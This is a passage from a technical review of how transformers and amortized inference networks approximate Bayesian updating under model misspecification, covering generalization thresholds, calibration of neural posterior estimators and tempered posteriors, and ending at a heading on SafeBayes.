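The network generalizes and memorizes with different circuits. To generalize, it uses an induction head, a pair of attention layers that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. To memorize, it combines evidence from the whole context into one internal vector that identifies the chain, and a later layer uses this vector to retrieve stored transition probabilities. Replacing this vector with one from a context generated by another chain made the network predict as if that chain had generated its context. The vector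 appears to encode a posterior over the training chains. This experiment is better evidence of Bayesian computation than a correlation between internal vectors and uncertainty, because it shows that changing the vector changes the forecasts.

The lower boundary comes from a race between the memorizing and generalizing circuits. Slowing the learning of the generalizing circuit roughly doubled the number of chains needed for generalization. Speeding up memorization, by giving the network the chain's identity during training, raised the number about tenfold. At the boundary, the outcome could depend on chance. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks, each with a different random seed, on 94 chains. Some generalized early, while others had not done so after 50,000 steps. The same training distribution can therefore produce networks that behave very differently outside the model class.

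The upper boundary appears to come from limited memory. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, the largest number of chains it could use to beat the generalizing predictor grew roughly exponentially with the size of the internal vector, until the vector could hold a whole transition matrix. Removing one layer from the part that retrieves transition probabilities reduced this number about tenfold.

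The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because no finite training run can confirm that a network will never memorize. The time between learning to generalize and starting to memorize grew steeply with the number of chains, and Gibson and colleagues estimated the number at which this time would become infinite. A second method gave about 5,000.

If limited memory is what makes transformers generalize, larger networks should need more tasks before they generalize permanently. Wurgaft and colleagues did find more memorization in transformers with wider feedforward layers. But Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold number of tasks did not change when they widened the network's internal vectors from 128 to 1,024 components. Penalizing large weights did lower the threshold, so the way training favors some solutions over others seems to matter more than capacity in their setting.

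### Training on part of a sphere

In all these experiments, the training tasks were a sample from the same distribution as the test tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead left a region of tasks out of training. Their weight vectors have ten components and length one, so each is a point on a sphere. They drew training vectors only from a cap, the set of points within some angle of a fixed pole. A 90° cap covers half the sphere, and a 180° cap covers all of it.

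Transformers trained on caps smaller than about 120° predicted well for new vectors inside the cap, but their errors grew outside it. Those trained on larger caps predicted about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. When the outputs had noise of variance 0.25, the threshold was about 135°.

Exact Bayesian updating cannot learn a weight vector outside the training cap. With noisy outputs, its estimate is always an average of vectors in the cap. Without noise, ten examples usually determine the weight vector exactly, and a vector outside the cap has prior probability zero, so Bayes' rule gives no forecast. Goddard and colleagues therefore use the nearest vector in the cap as a reference for the best that exact updating could do. For a 120° cap and a test vector 175° from the pole, the nearest vector is 55° away and gives a squared error of about 0.85, compared with 1 for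 always predicting zero and close to zero for the transformer.

The missing region is smaller than one would guess from the angles, because most of a ten-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. The next table shows the share of the sphere in each cap and how much knowing the cap would lower the squared error before the first example, compared with assuming all vectors on the sphere are equally likely.

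| Angle of cap | Share of sphere in training | Error saved by knowing the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 58% |
| 90° | 50% | 6.7% |
| 105° | 78% | 1.5% |
| 120° | 94% | 0.14% |
| 135° | 99.3% | 0.003% |

Near the transition, learning where the cap ends therefore barely reduces a network's training loss. This fits the trade-off between complexity and loss described by Wurgaft and colleagues, since a special rule for the cap would add complexity for little benefit. But it cannot be the full explanation, because Goddard and colleagues also found the transition near 120° in three dimensions, where a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere and knowing the cap reduces error by about 6%. Changing the number of layers from two to ten did not move the transition.

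They also varied the number of training vectors from 4 to 2,048 and found three phases:

- With too few vectors, the transformers failed on new vectors both inside and outside the cap.
- With many vectors from a small cap, they handled new vectors inside it but not outside.
- With many vectors from a large cap, they handled new vectors everywhere.

More of one kind of diversity partly made up for less of the other near the boundary of the third phase. Similar transitions appeared in a classification task and in regression on small neural networks, though at different angles.

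Specialization also helps when the context is short. Transformers trained on small caps then beat ordinary least squares inside the cap, because training had already narrowed down roughly where the weight vector was. A transformer that works everywhere loses this advantage. Whether to widen the prior to get generalization therefore depends on how likely tasks outside the training region are in use.

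### New combinations with no posterior

Transformers can also generalize by recombining parts of their training processes. Panwar and colleagues tested this with functions that are weighted sums of ten terms, each the product of two input components. An input with ten components has 55 such products, counting squares, so there are about 29 billion possible sets of ten. They trained transformers on 10 to 5,000 of these sets and tested them on others.

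With few training sets, the transformers did poorly on new sets. As the number of training sets increased, their predictions approached those of the lasso, a regression method that favors solutions with few nonzero coefficients among all 55. Eventually they performed about equally well on old and new sets, although they did somewhat worse on the old ones than before. Even 5,000 sets are a tiny fraction of the total, so the transformers could not have seen most of the sets they handled.

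Because these outputs had no noise, the posterior is undefined when no training function fits every example exactly, which is generally the case after more than ten examples from a new set. The transformers still gave sensible predictions, which matched those of a transformer trained on all possible sets. Yadlowsky and colleagues may have had less success with sums of lines and sines because their transformer trained on only two kinds of function. Panwar's networks also failed when they had few kinds to learn from.

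Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, report a similar result in small transformers trained on mixtures of processes. These networks generalized compositionally, combining learned rules in new ways, even when the posterior was undefined. The prompt "abaa" in Reizinger and colleagues' experiment is a similar case. Every training string follows both rules, so Bayes' rule does not determine which one the model should still follow when the other is broken.

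They conclude that no form of generalized Bayesian inference that uses only the training data can explain this behavior. The restriction to the training data matters because a wider prior that gave some probability to strings following only one rule would have a posterior after "abaa" and could favor the same continuation. A normal prior over weight vectors accounts for ridge regression in much the same way, but nobody has identified the wider prior for these transformers. *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, a companion abstract, hypothesizes that the transformers learn general algorithms instead of only fitting the training mixture.

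Ujváry and colleagues also found that transformers were less likely than exact updating to put nearly all their weight on one component of the mixture. This could help in cases like Huszár's fair coin, where a mixture of the false hypotheses predicts best.

### Failures when whole directions are missing

A stronger claim is that transformers trained on regression have learned least squares itself, which works for any linear function and any inputs. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) provided early support for this, finding that a transformer closely matched least squares at every context length when the weight vectors and inputs had 20 components.

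Even on familiar data, that transformer doesn't match least squares exactly. Without noise, least squares has zero error after 20 examples, while the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 and 0.0006 after 40. Liu, Grogan and colleagues found in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* that transformers' squared error stopped improving at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude above that of simple algorithms. Such small errors rarely matter for forecasting, but they suggest that the networks approximate least squares over a certain range instead of carrying it out.

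Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested the claim on unfamiliar data. They also used 20 dimensions, but confined either the training inputs or the training weight vectors to a random 10-dimensional subspace. In both cases, the transformer predicted well within the subspace used in training and failed outside it. Least squares works equally well in any direction, so Hill and colleagues conclude that it cannot be what the transformers learned.

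The two versions fail for different reasons, and neither failure shows a departure from Bayesian updating. When the training weight vectors are confined to a subspace, the transformer makes much the same error as the exact Bayesian predictor for the training prior, which also ignores the ten directions outside that subspace. If the true weight vector lies entirely in those directions, even the best hypothesis in the class predicts zero for every input.

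Learning this restriction also reduces training error. A predictor restricted to the subspace needs only ten examples to determine the function, while least squares in the full space needs 20. This lowers the squared error, averaged over a prompt with 40 predictions, by about an eighth of the output variance. The subspace also takes little storage, since ten vectors describe it. If the account by Wurgaft and colleagues extends to this case, it predicts that transformers will specialize.

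When the inputs are confined to a subspace, specializing brings no such gain. The training outputs would be the same if every weight outside the subspace were zero, so least squares in 20 dimensions and least squares in ten fit the training data equally well. The transformer never had to use the missing input directions. This resembles the failure Hülskamp and colleagues found when they enlarged the inputs to a PFN. There, the true rule was still in the model class, but the inputs were unfamiliar.

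Together, these experiments rule out some simple explanations of when transformers generalize. Training on many tasks is not enough, because Hill and colleagues drew a new weight vector for every training prompt and their transformers still failed to generalize. The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained needed only tens of thousands of vectors, but these pointed in every direction. Some variation in every direction is not enough either, since the vectors in even a small cap of Goddard's sphere span the whole space.

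The successful cases met two conditions. First, each new task was a new combination of familiar input directions, products of components, or rules. Second, training included so many combinations that a rule for all combinations had only slightly higher loss than a rule specific to the training ones. This pattern fits the regression experiments best. In the experiments on rules, the prompts had no weight in the training loss, so the second condition cannot explain which rule the transformers kept.

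The failures with new inputs may also come partly from a lack of variety in the training inputs. Hill and colleagues found similar results when they changed the dimension of the training subspace. But Goddard and colleagues varied the diversity of training inputs in their regression experiments and found a transition to better generalization, as they had for weight vectors, though a noisier one.

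## Are the uncertainties reported by amortized inference networks too narrow under mismatch?

The regression transformers above output a single number for each prediction, so their results cannot show overconfidence. Many amortized inference networks output a full posterior over parameters, and under mismatch this posterior is often too narrow. Exact Bayesian updating would produce part of that overconfidence too.

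### Learning a posterior from a simulator

Many scientific models are simulators, programs that turn parameters such as an infection rate into artificial data such as daily case counts. Running them is easy, but computing their likelihood is often infeasible. Neural posterior estimation doesn't require the likelihood. It draws parameters $\theta$ from the prior, simulates a dataset $x$ from them, and trains a network $q(\theta\mid x)$ to give high probability to the parameters that produced the dataset. Usually, one part of this network, the summary network, compresses the dataset into a few numbers, and another part, the inference network, turns these numbers into a distribution over parameters.

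As with forecasts, the log loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the exact posterior $p(\theta\mid x)$ to the network's posterior, averaged over datasets from the simulator. A scientist would prefer an average over real datasets, but there are usually too few of them, and nobody knows their exact posteriors.

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the process behind the real data differs from the simulator, which is called a simulation gap. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) creates several such gaps on purpose. In an epidemic model, reporting delays lower the recorded infections by 5% on weekends and move the missing cases to Monday. In a tumor model, the observed data lack cells from the tumor's core, as if they had died.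 In a third task, the star simulator is correct, but the observed stars come from an unusual group that the training prior covers poorly.

In the first two gaps, the model is misspecified because no parameter value reproduces the real process, but in the third, the model class still contains that process. Schmitt and colleagues count all such cases as simulation gaps, because in each one the network may never have learned to handle the data.

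### Two errors that look alike

Under misspecification, posteriors over parameters can be wrong for the same two reasons as forecasts. The exact posterior can be misleading, as in the wrong-variance example, or the network can approximate it poorly on data unlike its training data.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), once it has converged, has only the first of these errors. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) explain in *BayesFlow 2* that it returns the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the assumed model, even if that model represents reality poorly. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) notes that, with enough data, the resulting estimate is wrong but interpretable as the best parameter value within the assumed model class. The output of a network that has drifted cannot be interpreted this way, and Kühmichel and colleagues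 warn that it may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update of the assumed model.

Comparing a network with MCMC on the same dataset therefore measures only the drift. Comparing the network with the true parameter measures both errors together, but this is possible only if researchers know the true value and the parameter still has a clear meaning in the process that generated the data.

### What a calibration check can miss

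Researchers usually check calibration with the coverage test described earlier, using simulated datasets for which they know the true parameters. Simulation-based calibration is a finer version of this check. For each simulated dataset, it draws samples from the network's posterior and records the true parameter's rank among them. If the network is calibrated, every rank is equally likely. Too many extreme ranks mean the posteriors are too narrow, and too many middle ranks mean they are too wide. Such checks need hundreds of posteriors, which an amortized network can produce almost instantly.

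Both checks average over datasets from the simulator, as the training loss does. A dataset that the simulator almost never produces has almost no effect on the result, so passing gives no evidence about real data outside the simulator. For example, Schmitt and colleagues report a network that had excellent calibration on simulated data, but its error grew under most of the gaps they introduced.

A network can also pass a calibration check while learning nothing from the data. Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision*, point out that the prior is perfectly calibrated. Suppose there are 100 measurements with variance 1, and their unknown mean has a normal prior with standard deviation 5. The prior's 95% interval is 19.6 wide, and the exact posterior's is 0.39 wide. Over many simulated datasets,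 both intervals contain the true mean 95% of the time.

Olischläger and colleagues describe how training can get stuck close to this state for some parameters. If the summary network has not yet extracted any information about a parameter, the inference network learns to ignore the corresponding outputs, so the summary network receives almost no training signal to improve them. The resulting intervals for that parameter are calibrated but much too wide, and this can happen without any simulation gap.

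### Coverage under deliberate misspecification

Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*, ran the first benchmark of these networks under misspecification. They chose three models whose exact posteriors they could sample, simulated 50 datasets from each, and distorted the datasets at four increasing levels. They tested networks that learn the posterior directly, the likelihood, or the ratio of the likelihood to the overall probability of the data.

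Their coverage test isolates drift by drawing parameters from the exact posterior for the distorted data and counting how often the network's credible regions contain them. If a network reproduces the exact posterior, its 95% regions will have 95% coverage at every level of distortion, no matter how misleading that posterior is.

The simplest model shows how different this is from covering the truth. As in the wrong-variance example, it estimates a mean from 100 normal measurements, assuming a variance of 1. The distortion adds independent noise to every measurement. In one version, the network receives only the mean and standard deviation of the 100 values. The table gives the exact posterior's coverage of the true mean, calculated from this set-up, and the distance of the standard deviation from its training average.

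| Standard deviation of added noise | Exact 95% interval covers the true mean | Distance of the second input from its training average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0 standard deviations |
| 1 | 83% | 6 |
| 2 | 62% | 17 |
| 3 | 46% | 30 |
| 4 | 37% | 44 |

At the highest level of mismatch, an exact copy of the posterior would get a perfect score in Cannon and colleagues' test, even though its 95% intervals would miss the true mean nearly two times in three. A network with intervals wide enough to cover the true mean would appear far too cautious.

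As the noise increased, the networks' posteriors generally became more overconfident relative to the exact posterior, and coverage varied more between networks that differed only in their random seed. When the added noise had a standard deviation of 2, the results from the network that estimates the posterior did not overlap with those from the network that estimates the likelihood. Cannon and colleagues attribute such failures to data in the tails of the training distribution. In this model, the exact posterior does not depend on the measurements' standard deviation, but the networks take it as an input and were not trained on values this large.

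Low coverage does not show that an interval is too narrow, because the interval may be in the wrong place instead. A misplaced interval is overconfident even if its width is right. For example, if a normal posterior has the correct width but its center is off by two standard deviations, its 95% interval contains only 48% of the exact posterior's probability. The two posteriors that did not overlap must have been misplaced, at least one of them badly.

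The other two models gave similar results. In a model of financial returns with changing volatility, the distortion multiplied 16 consecutive values out of 100 by a large factor to imitate a market shock, and coverage worsened for all three kinds of network. In the last model, which has five parameters and only four observations, the networks also became more overconfident as the distortion grew.

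Cannon and colleagues compared the networks with an older method, approximate Bayesian computation, which runs the simulator 100,000 times and keeps the 1% of parameter values whose output is closest to the data. On the normal measurements, its posteriors were too wide at every level of distortion, so mismatch does not make every approximate method overconfident. On the five-parameter model, they were slightly too narrow at the highest level. The method was also overconfident on the financial model, probably because of bias.

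Some of the networks' overconfidence may have causes other than mismatch. The review *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) notes that many neural methods tend to produce overconfident posteriors, and Cannon and colleagues cite evidence of imperfect calibration even when the simulator is correct. The benchmark accounts for this by including undistorted data, so the change in coverage as distortion increases is better evidence about mismatch than the coverage at any single level.

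### Drift near the training data

A network can report too little uncertainty even when the assumed model could easily have produced the data. In *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 1,024 simulated datasets to estimate ten means. Each mean has a standard normal prior and one observation with noise of variance 1, so its exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.71, whatever the data. When all ten observations were close to 2, the network's posterior collapsed to almost zero width.

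Such data are not extreme. About 3% of datasets from this simulator lie at least as far from the center, so the 1,024 training datasets should include roughly 30. But those 30 lie in different directions, so few or none resemble a dataset with ten values near 2. The exact posterior has the right width here, and all the overconfidence comes from drift.

Drift can also put a posterior in the wrong place. Mishra and colleagues tested a network trained on a standard simulator of nerve cells. The test data came from the same simulator, but with parameters centered two prior standard deviations below their usual values. Parameters from the network's posterior produced voltage curves that did not match the data. Another network, applied to real data on air passengers from 15 European countries to the United States, gave intervals for one coefficient that were highly inaccurate for many countries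 compared with MCMC. A training method that also uses real data removed most of this discrepancy.

The number of outputs in the summary network affects which kinds of mismatch move the estimated posterior away from the exact one. Schmitt and colleagues trained networks to estimate two means from 100 observations, then changed the prior, changed the variance of the data or replaced some observations with noise from another distribution. Under the assumed model, the exact posterior can be computed from the two sample means alone. The changed variance and the noise barely affected a summary network with two outputs. With four outputs, both changes increased the error in the posterior's center. The extra outputs let the network respond to features of the data that don't affect the exact posterior, as the unneeded standard deviation may have done in Cannon's benchmark.

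Changing the prior increased the errors of both networks. The errors were measured against the exact posterior, and the changed parameters still belonged to the model class, so the problem was again drift.

Schmitt and colleagues also studied a psychological model of reaction times, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. On clean simulated data, the network's posterior was almost the same as the one from MCMC. The two differed considerably when 10% of the responses were unusually slow, as if the participant's mind had wandered. The network therefore approximated the assumed model's posterior poorly on these data. Either posterior could still be closer to the participants' real parameters, because MCMC also relied on the assumed model, which treats the slow responses as ordinary decisions.

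### Posteriors learned in context

Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, tested networks, including transformers, that read a dataset as context and output a posterior for the parameters of an assumed model. They compared training with the loss described above, the forward KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ from the exact posterior $p$ to the network's posterior $q$, and training with the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. The reverse divergence requires a computable likelihood, but it allows training on datasets from any source.

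In the mismatch test, the assumed model was a nonlinear regression, but the data came from another process. The table gives squared prediction errors for networks that output a flexible family of distributions. For the last column, the training datasets came from the same process as the test data, but the assumed model was still the nonlinear regression.

| True process | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Reverse KL, matching data |
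|---|---|---|---|
| Linear functions | 7.95 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Gaussian process | 8.56 | 0.120 | 0.055 |

Mismatch is probably not the main reason for the forward loss's large errors. Even without mismatch, on data from the assumed one-dimensional nonlinear model, transformers had an error of 16.1 with the forward loss and 0.39 with the reverse loss. Mittal and colleagues suggest that the forward loss averages over separate groups of parameter values that fit the data well. The posterior would then be too wide, because it would also cover the poorly fitting values between those groups.

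The reverse loss has the opposite weakness. In a test inside the model class, the networks had to find the centers of two clusters, where swapping the cluster labels gives an equally good answer. The network's posterior included both labelings when trained with the forward loss, but only one with the reverse loss. The reverse loss gave a lower prediction error (0.47 against 0.62), even though its posterior was further from the MCMC samples (a squared distance of 3.00 against 1.20).

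The error measure used by Mittal and colleagues favors narrow posteriors. They draw parameters from the posterior, make a prediction from each draw and average the squared errors. This average equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the predictions across draws, so shrinking the posterior around the same mean prediction always lowers the measured error. Their results are good evidence about which loss leads to better predictions under mismatch, but not about whether the uncertainty is large enough.

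The same limit applies to their tests on real tabular data. A transformer trained with the reverse loss and no real data reached 78% accuracy using a nonlinear classification model, compared with 62% for the forward loss and 51% for parameters drawn at random from the prior.

Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, compared whole posteriors instead of predictions. They trained separate transformers for variants of three kinds of statistical model and tested them on 50 synthetic and 17 real datasets. For each dataset, they compared 1,000 samples from the transformer with samples from the exact posterior, nearly always drawn by MCMC. They then used a classifier to tell the two sets apart. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than chance, and 1 means it separated them perfectly.

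| Assumed model | Synthetic data | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear models | 0.657 | 0.648 |
| Factor analysis | 0.568 | 0.751 |
| Gaussian mixtures | 0.825 | 0.881 |

The posteriors for generalized linear models, a family that includes linear regression, were as close to the exact ones on real data as on synthetic data. Reuter and colleagues attribute this to training on inputs from TabPFN's generator, which produces very varied tables. Factor analysis and mixture models were less accurate on real data, possibly because they must generate the features themselves, whereas a regression model takes its features as given and can be trained on features of any kind. In a separate test, performance was fairly stable under small shifts in the data but worsened under larger ones.

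Varied inputs can therefore reduce drift, but they do not correct an exact posterior that is itself misleading. Real tables rarely follow a linear model exactly, and a transformer with a perfect score would reproduce any overconfidence caused by the linear assumption. The classifier's score also combines errors in width and location, so it does not show whether the remaining differences made the posteriors too narrow.

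### When fitting the features makes the labels worse

PFNs for tables predict labels instead of parameters, but their exact target can also be misleading. In *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) identify a cause in the training prior. Each hypothesis in the prior describes both how a table's features are distributed and how the label depends on them. The paper calls a prior separable if these two parts are independent, so that the features alone give no information about the labeling rule.

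The priors of common PFNs are generally not separable. In a random causal graph, the same mechanism generates the features and the label. Mixing two kinds of generator also links the feature distribution to the labeling rule, unless both kinds have the same prior over feature distributions or over labeling rules.

To see why this matters, let $P$ be the true process and $p$ a hypothesis. The KL divergence for a row with features $X$ and label $Y$ is the sum of two parts:

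$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(P_X\,\|\,p_X)}_{\text{features}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P_X}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{Y\mid X}\,\|\,p_{Y\mid X}\big)\right]}_{\text{labels}}.$$

Exact updating favors the hypothesis with the smallest sum. If the prior is separable, the class contains every combination of its feature distributions and labeling rules, so the best hypothesis has the best available labeling rule. If the prior is not separable, the best hypothesis overall may have a poor labeling rule.

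For example, suppose the only feature is standard normal, the label is a fair coin toss, and the class contains two hypotheses. The first has the correct feature distribution but gives label 1 a probability of 0.8, for a divergence of 0.22 nats. The second has the correct label probability but puts the feature's mean at 1 instead of 0, for a divergence of 0.5 nats. As the table grows, the posterior concentrates on the first hypothesis because its total divergence is smaller. The forecast for label 1 therefore approaches 0.8, even though the second hypothesis gives the correct 0.5. Kobialka and colleagues prove that this loss in label accuracy can be arbitrarily large. When a table has many features and only one label, errors in the feature distribution can more easily outweigh errors in the label distribution.

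When the context is short, the link between features and labels also makes the features of the row being predicted evidence about the labeling rule. For example, if the context contains many points from one cluster and very few from another, a new point far from both is more likely to belong to the poorly known cluster, and an exact predictor will take this into account. For typical rows, this effect fades as the context grows, unlike the loss in label accuracy under misspecification.

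Even an exact Bayesian predictor can fail a martingale check if researchers choose the features of the added rows, because the predictor treats those features as evidence. This makes it harder to tell drift from exact updating. In one small example, Kobialka and colleagues found that a reference calculation that ignored the new row's features overstated a PFN's approximation error by a factor of about 95.

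Nobody yet knows how much non-separable priors harm the PFNs in common use. A direct test would require retraining a full-size model on a separable version of its prior. The link in these priors can also help when real data have a similar link. Kobialka and colleagues trained a PFN to use extra unlabeled rows, and on real classification tables it was 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate than a matching model without those rows.

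## Does tempering the evidence help, and do trained networks do it?

When the model class is wrong, the exact posterior is often too narrow, and a network that approximates it well will be too narrow too. A tempered posterior makes the evidence count for less by raising the likelihood to a power $\alpha$, usually below one:

$$p_\alpha(\theta\mid x_{1:n})\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,p(x_{1:n}\mid\theta)^{\alpha}.$$

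A power of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a power of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Statisticians also call the tempered posterior a power posterior or fractional posterior, and often call the power $\alpha$ the learning rate.

The power multiplies each observation's contribution to the log-odds between two hypotheses by $\alpha$ and leaves the prior's contribution unchanged. For the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, three heads and one tail ordinarily give odds of 16 to 1 in favor of 0.8. A power of 1/2 reduces the odds to 4 to 1, the same as after a single head without tempering, and lowers the predicted probability of heads from 0.76 to 0.68.

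There is a justification for this that doesn't assume any hypothesis is true. As *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* explains, one can define the posterior as the distribution $q$ over hypotheses that best trades off fit to the data against closeness to the prior. With a power, $q$ minimizes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\left[-\log p(x_{1:n}\mid\theta)\right]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big),$$

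so $\alpha$ sets the exchange rate between the two. The first term averages the losses of the individual hypotheses. The loss of their averaged forecast can be much lower.

### Fewer effective observations

With a uniform prior over a coin's bias, the tempered forecast for heads after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(\alpha h+1)/(\alpha n+2)$, where $\alpha$ is the power applied to the likelihood. Ordinary updating would give the same forecast after $\alpha n$ tosses with the same frequency of heads. If a clerk mistakenly recorded every toss twice, $\alpha = 1/2$ would exactly correct for the duplication.

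Tempering also works for the model that assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4. Its tempered posterior for the mean has variance $1/(\alpha n)$. With 100 observations and $\alpha=1/4$, the posterior standard deviation is 0.2 instead of 0.1. This matches how much the sample mean really varies, so the 95% interval again covers the true mean 95% of the time. If the true variance were 1/4, the right power would be 4.

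This corrects the interval for the mean but hardly changes the forecast for the next observation. That forecast still assumes noise of variance 1, so the coverage of its 95% interval rises only from 67% to 68% of new observations. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) shows more generally that the choice of power can affect forecasts in small samples but makes no meaningful difference in moderate or large ones.

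Tempering can also prevent false certainty, and it does so better than discarding data. In Yang and Zhu's example, a fair coin is tossed 1,000 times and the two hypotheses put the probability of heads at 0.42 and 0.6. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/4 lowers the rate of near-certainty in the worse hypothesis from 14.8% to 1.2%, whereas keeping only 250 of the tosses would leave it at about 14%. Both changes cut the average evidence to a quarter, but tempering also cuts the random fluctuations to a quarter, while discarding tosses only halves them.

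When two hypotheses are equally close to the true process, tempering only delays overconfidence. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses are that its probability of heads is 1/3 or 2/3. After 100 tosses, ordinary updating puts more than 99% of the posterior probability on one hypothesis in 48% of runs. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/4 reduces that share to 0.7%. After 10,000 tosses, the share is 94% with ordinary updating and 79% with tempering.

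### When ordinary updating never finds the best hypothesis

In these examples, either ordinary updating eventually settles on the best hypothesis in the class, or there is no single best one. With infinitely many hypotheses, it can settle permanently on bad ones even though a much better one has substantial prior probability. Grünwald and Langford proved this for classification.

They start from a list of classifiers, which are rules that assign one of two labels to each input. To apply Bayes' rule, they turn each classifier into a hypothesis about the data by assuming that it errs at the same rate on every kind of input. This common assumption is wrong whenever some inputs are harder than others.

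Suppose the first classifier on the list errs on 20% of examples and each of the infinitely many others errs on 35%. These bad classifiers are all correct on the easy 30% of examples. On the hard 70%, each is right or wrong with equal probability, independently of the rest.

Among 10,000 examples, about 7,000 are hard, so a given bad classifier gets them all right with probability $2^{-7000}$. But the list is infinite, and the first classifier with a perfect record should appear somewhere around position $2^{7000}$. The proof uses a prior that falls off slowly, roughly as one over the position, so this classifier's prior probability costs it about 7,000 bits. The good classifier pays almost nothing for its prior, but its errors cost

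$$10{,}000\times H(0.2)\approx 7{,}219\text{ bits},$$

where $H(\mu)$ is the entropy in bits of a coin with bias $\mu$. The posterior therefore favors the lucky classifier by about 219 bits, although it will err on 35% of new examples. More data increase the margin. The lucky classifier eventually makes mistakes, but by then another one further down the list has a perfect record.

If the best classifier's error rate is $\mu$, the Bayesian classifier's error rate can stay at any value from $\mu$ up to just below $H(\mu)/2$. The gap is largest at $\mu=0.2$, where the Bayesian error rate can approach 36%. Grünwald and Langford also proved that the Bayesian error rate, averaged over time, cannot exceed $H(\mu)$, but this is a weak limit, since it is 72% for $\mu=0.2$. A simple method that minimizes an upper bound on each classifier's error does converge to the best error rate, so the failure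 is not caused by the data.

A little tempering would be enough to favor the good classifier in this example. With a power of 0.9, the penalty for its errors is about 6,500 bits, while the lucky classifier's prior penalty is still 7,000 bits. The power reduces the penalty for errors but not the prior penalty, which is large because the lucky classifier is one of a huge number of candidates.

### Regression with easy points

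The classification example is artificial, and Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same failure in ordinary linear regression. They use one model for each $p$, containing the first $p$ of up to 50 predictors, with standard priors on the coefficients and the noise variance. The true output is 0.1 times the sum of the first four predictors, plus noise.

The models assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere. In the data, each point is equally likely to be ordinary, with noise of variance 1/20, or easy, with all predictors and the output exactly zero. Easy points lie exactly on the true regression function. The best hypothesis in the class has the right four predictors, the right coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40. Its expected squared error is the lowest in the class and equals its noise variance.

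Until about 100 observations, ordinary updating had roughly three times the squared error of the best-in-class hypothesis, and its posterior favored models with far too many predictors. It was also overconfident, since its actual squared error was larger than the error it predicted. It recovered in very large samples, but more slowly when the researchers allowed 100 predictors instead of 50. They take this as a strong sign, though not a proof, that it would never recover with infinitely many predictors.

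Ordinary updating did very well when the easy points were removed and the noise was made uniform, even with unnecessary predictors added. A simpler version of the experiment, with polynomials, shows the overfitting more directly. The true curve is flat, and about half of the 100 points sit exactly on it at the origin. The ordinary posterior's curve still fits the noise in the other half, while a tempered posterior with a power of about 0.4 performs well.

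Grünwald and van Ommen call their set-up "very 'evilly chosen'" and say that further study is needed to learn whether real data cause similar problems. The effect shrank but persisted when they gave the easy points a little noise. One of the other priors they tried largely prevented the effect until they increased the share of easy points.

### How bad hypotheses make a good average

This result seems to conflict with the guarantee that exact updating loses little, in total log loss, against any hypothesis with reasonable prior probability. For a single regression hypothesis with noise variance $\sigma^2$, log loss and squared error go together:

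$$\text{expected log loss}=\frac{\text{expected squared error}}{2\sigma^2}+\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

A hypothesis with nearly the best log loss must therefore have nearly the best squared error. But the equation doesn't hold for an average of several hypotheses, such as the posterior predictive.

The overfitted models in the experiment follow the noisy points closely, so their estimated noise variance is low. At the origin they all make nearly the same prediction, so their average is a narrow forecast at the right value, with very low log loss on the easy half of the data. Away from the origin their predictions differ, which widens the averaged forecast enough to limit the log loss from its wrong center. The improvement on the easy points outweighs the harm on the others. The average in effect represents noise that varies, which no single hypothesis can express, but its predicted values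 are poor.

After about 90 observations in one run, the average's total log loss was more than 30 nats lower than that of the best-in-class hypothesis. If the data had come from the prior, a lead this large over the true hypothesis would have a probability below $e^{-30}$. The average still does no better than the hypothesis that fits best in hindsight, which in this run is an overfitted one, not the best-in-class hypothesis.

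This kind of misspecification does harm only when averages of hypotheses can get closer to the truth than any single hypothesis can. If they can't, Grünwald and van Ommen expect any power below one to be safe. Adding every average to the class would also prevent the harm, but in regression that would mean allowing noise distributions that are mixtures of arbitrarily many Gaussians, which is impractical.

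Whether tempering helps also depends on how the forecasts are scored. Grünwald and van Ommen say that someone who cares only about log loss should use ordinary Bayesian updating. Sequence models are trained to minimize log loss, so a network that copied the ordinary posterior predictive here would do well on its training objective while giving poor predicted values.

### Choosing the power with SafeBayes

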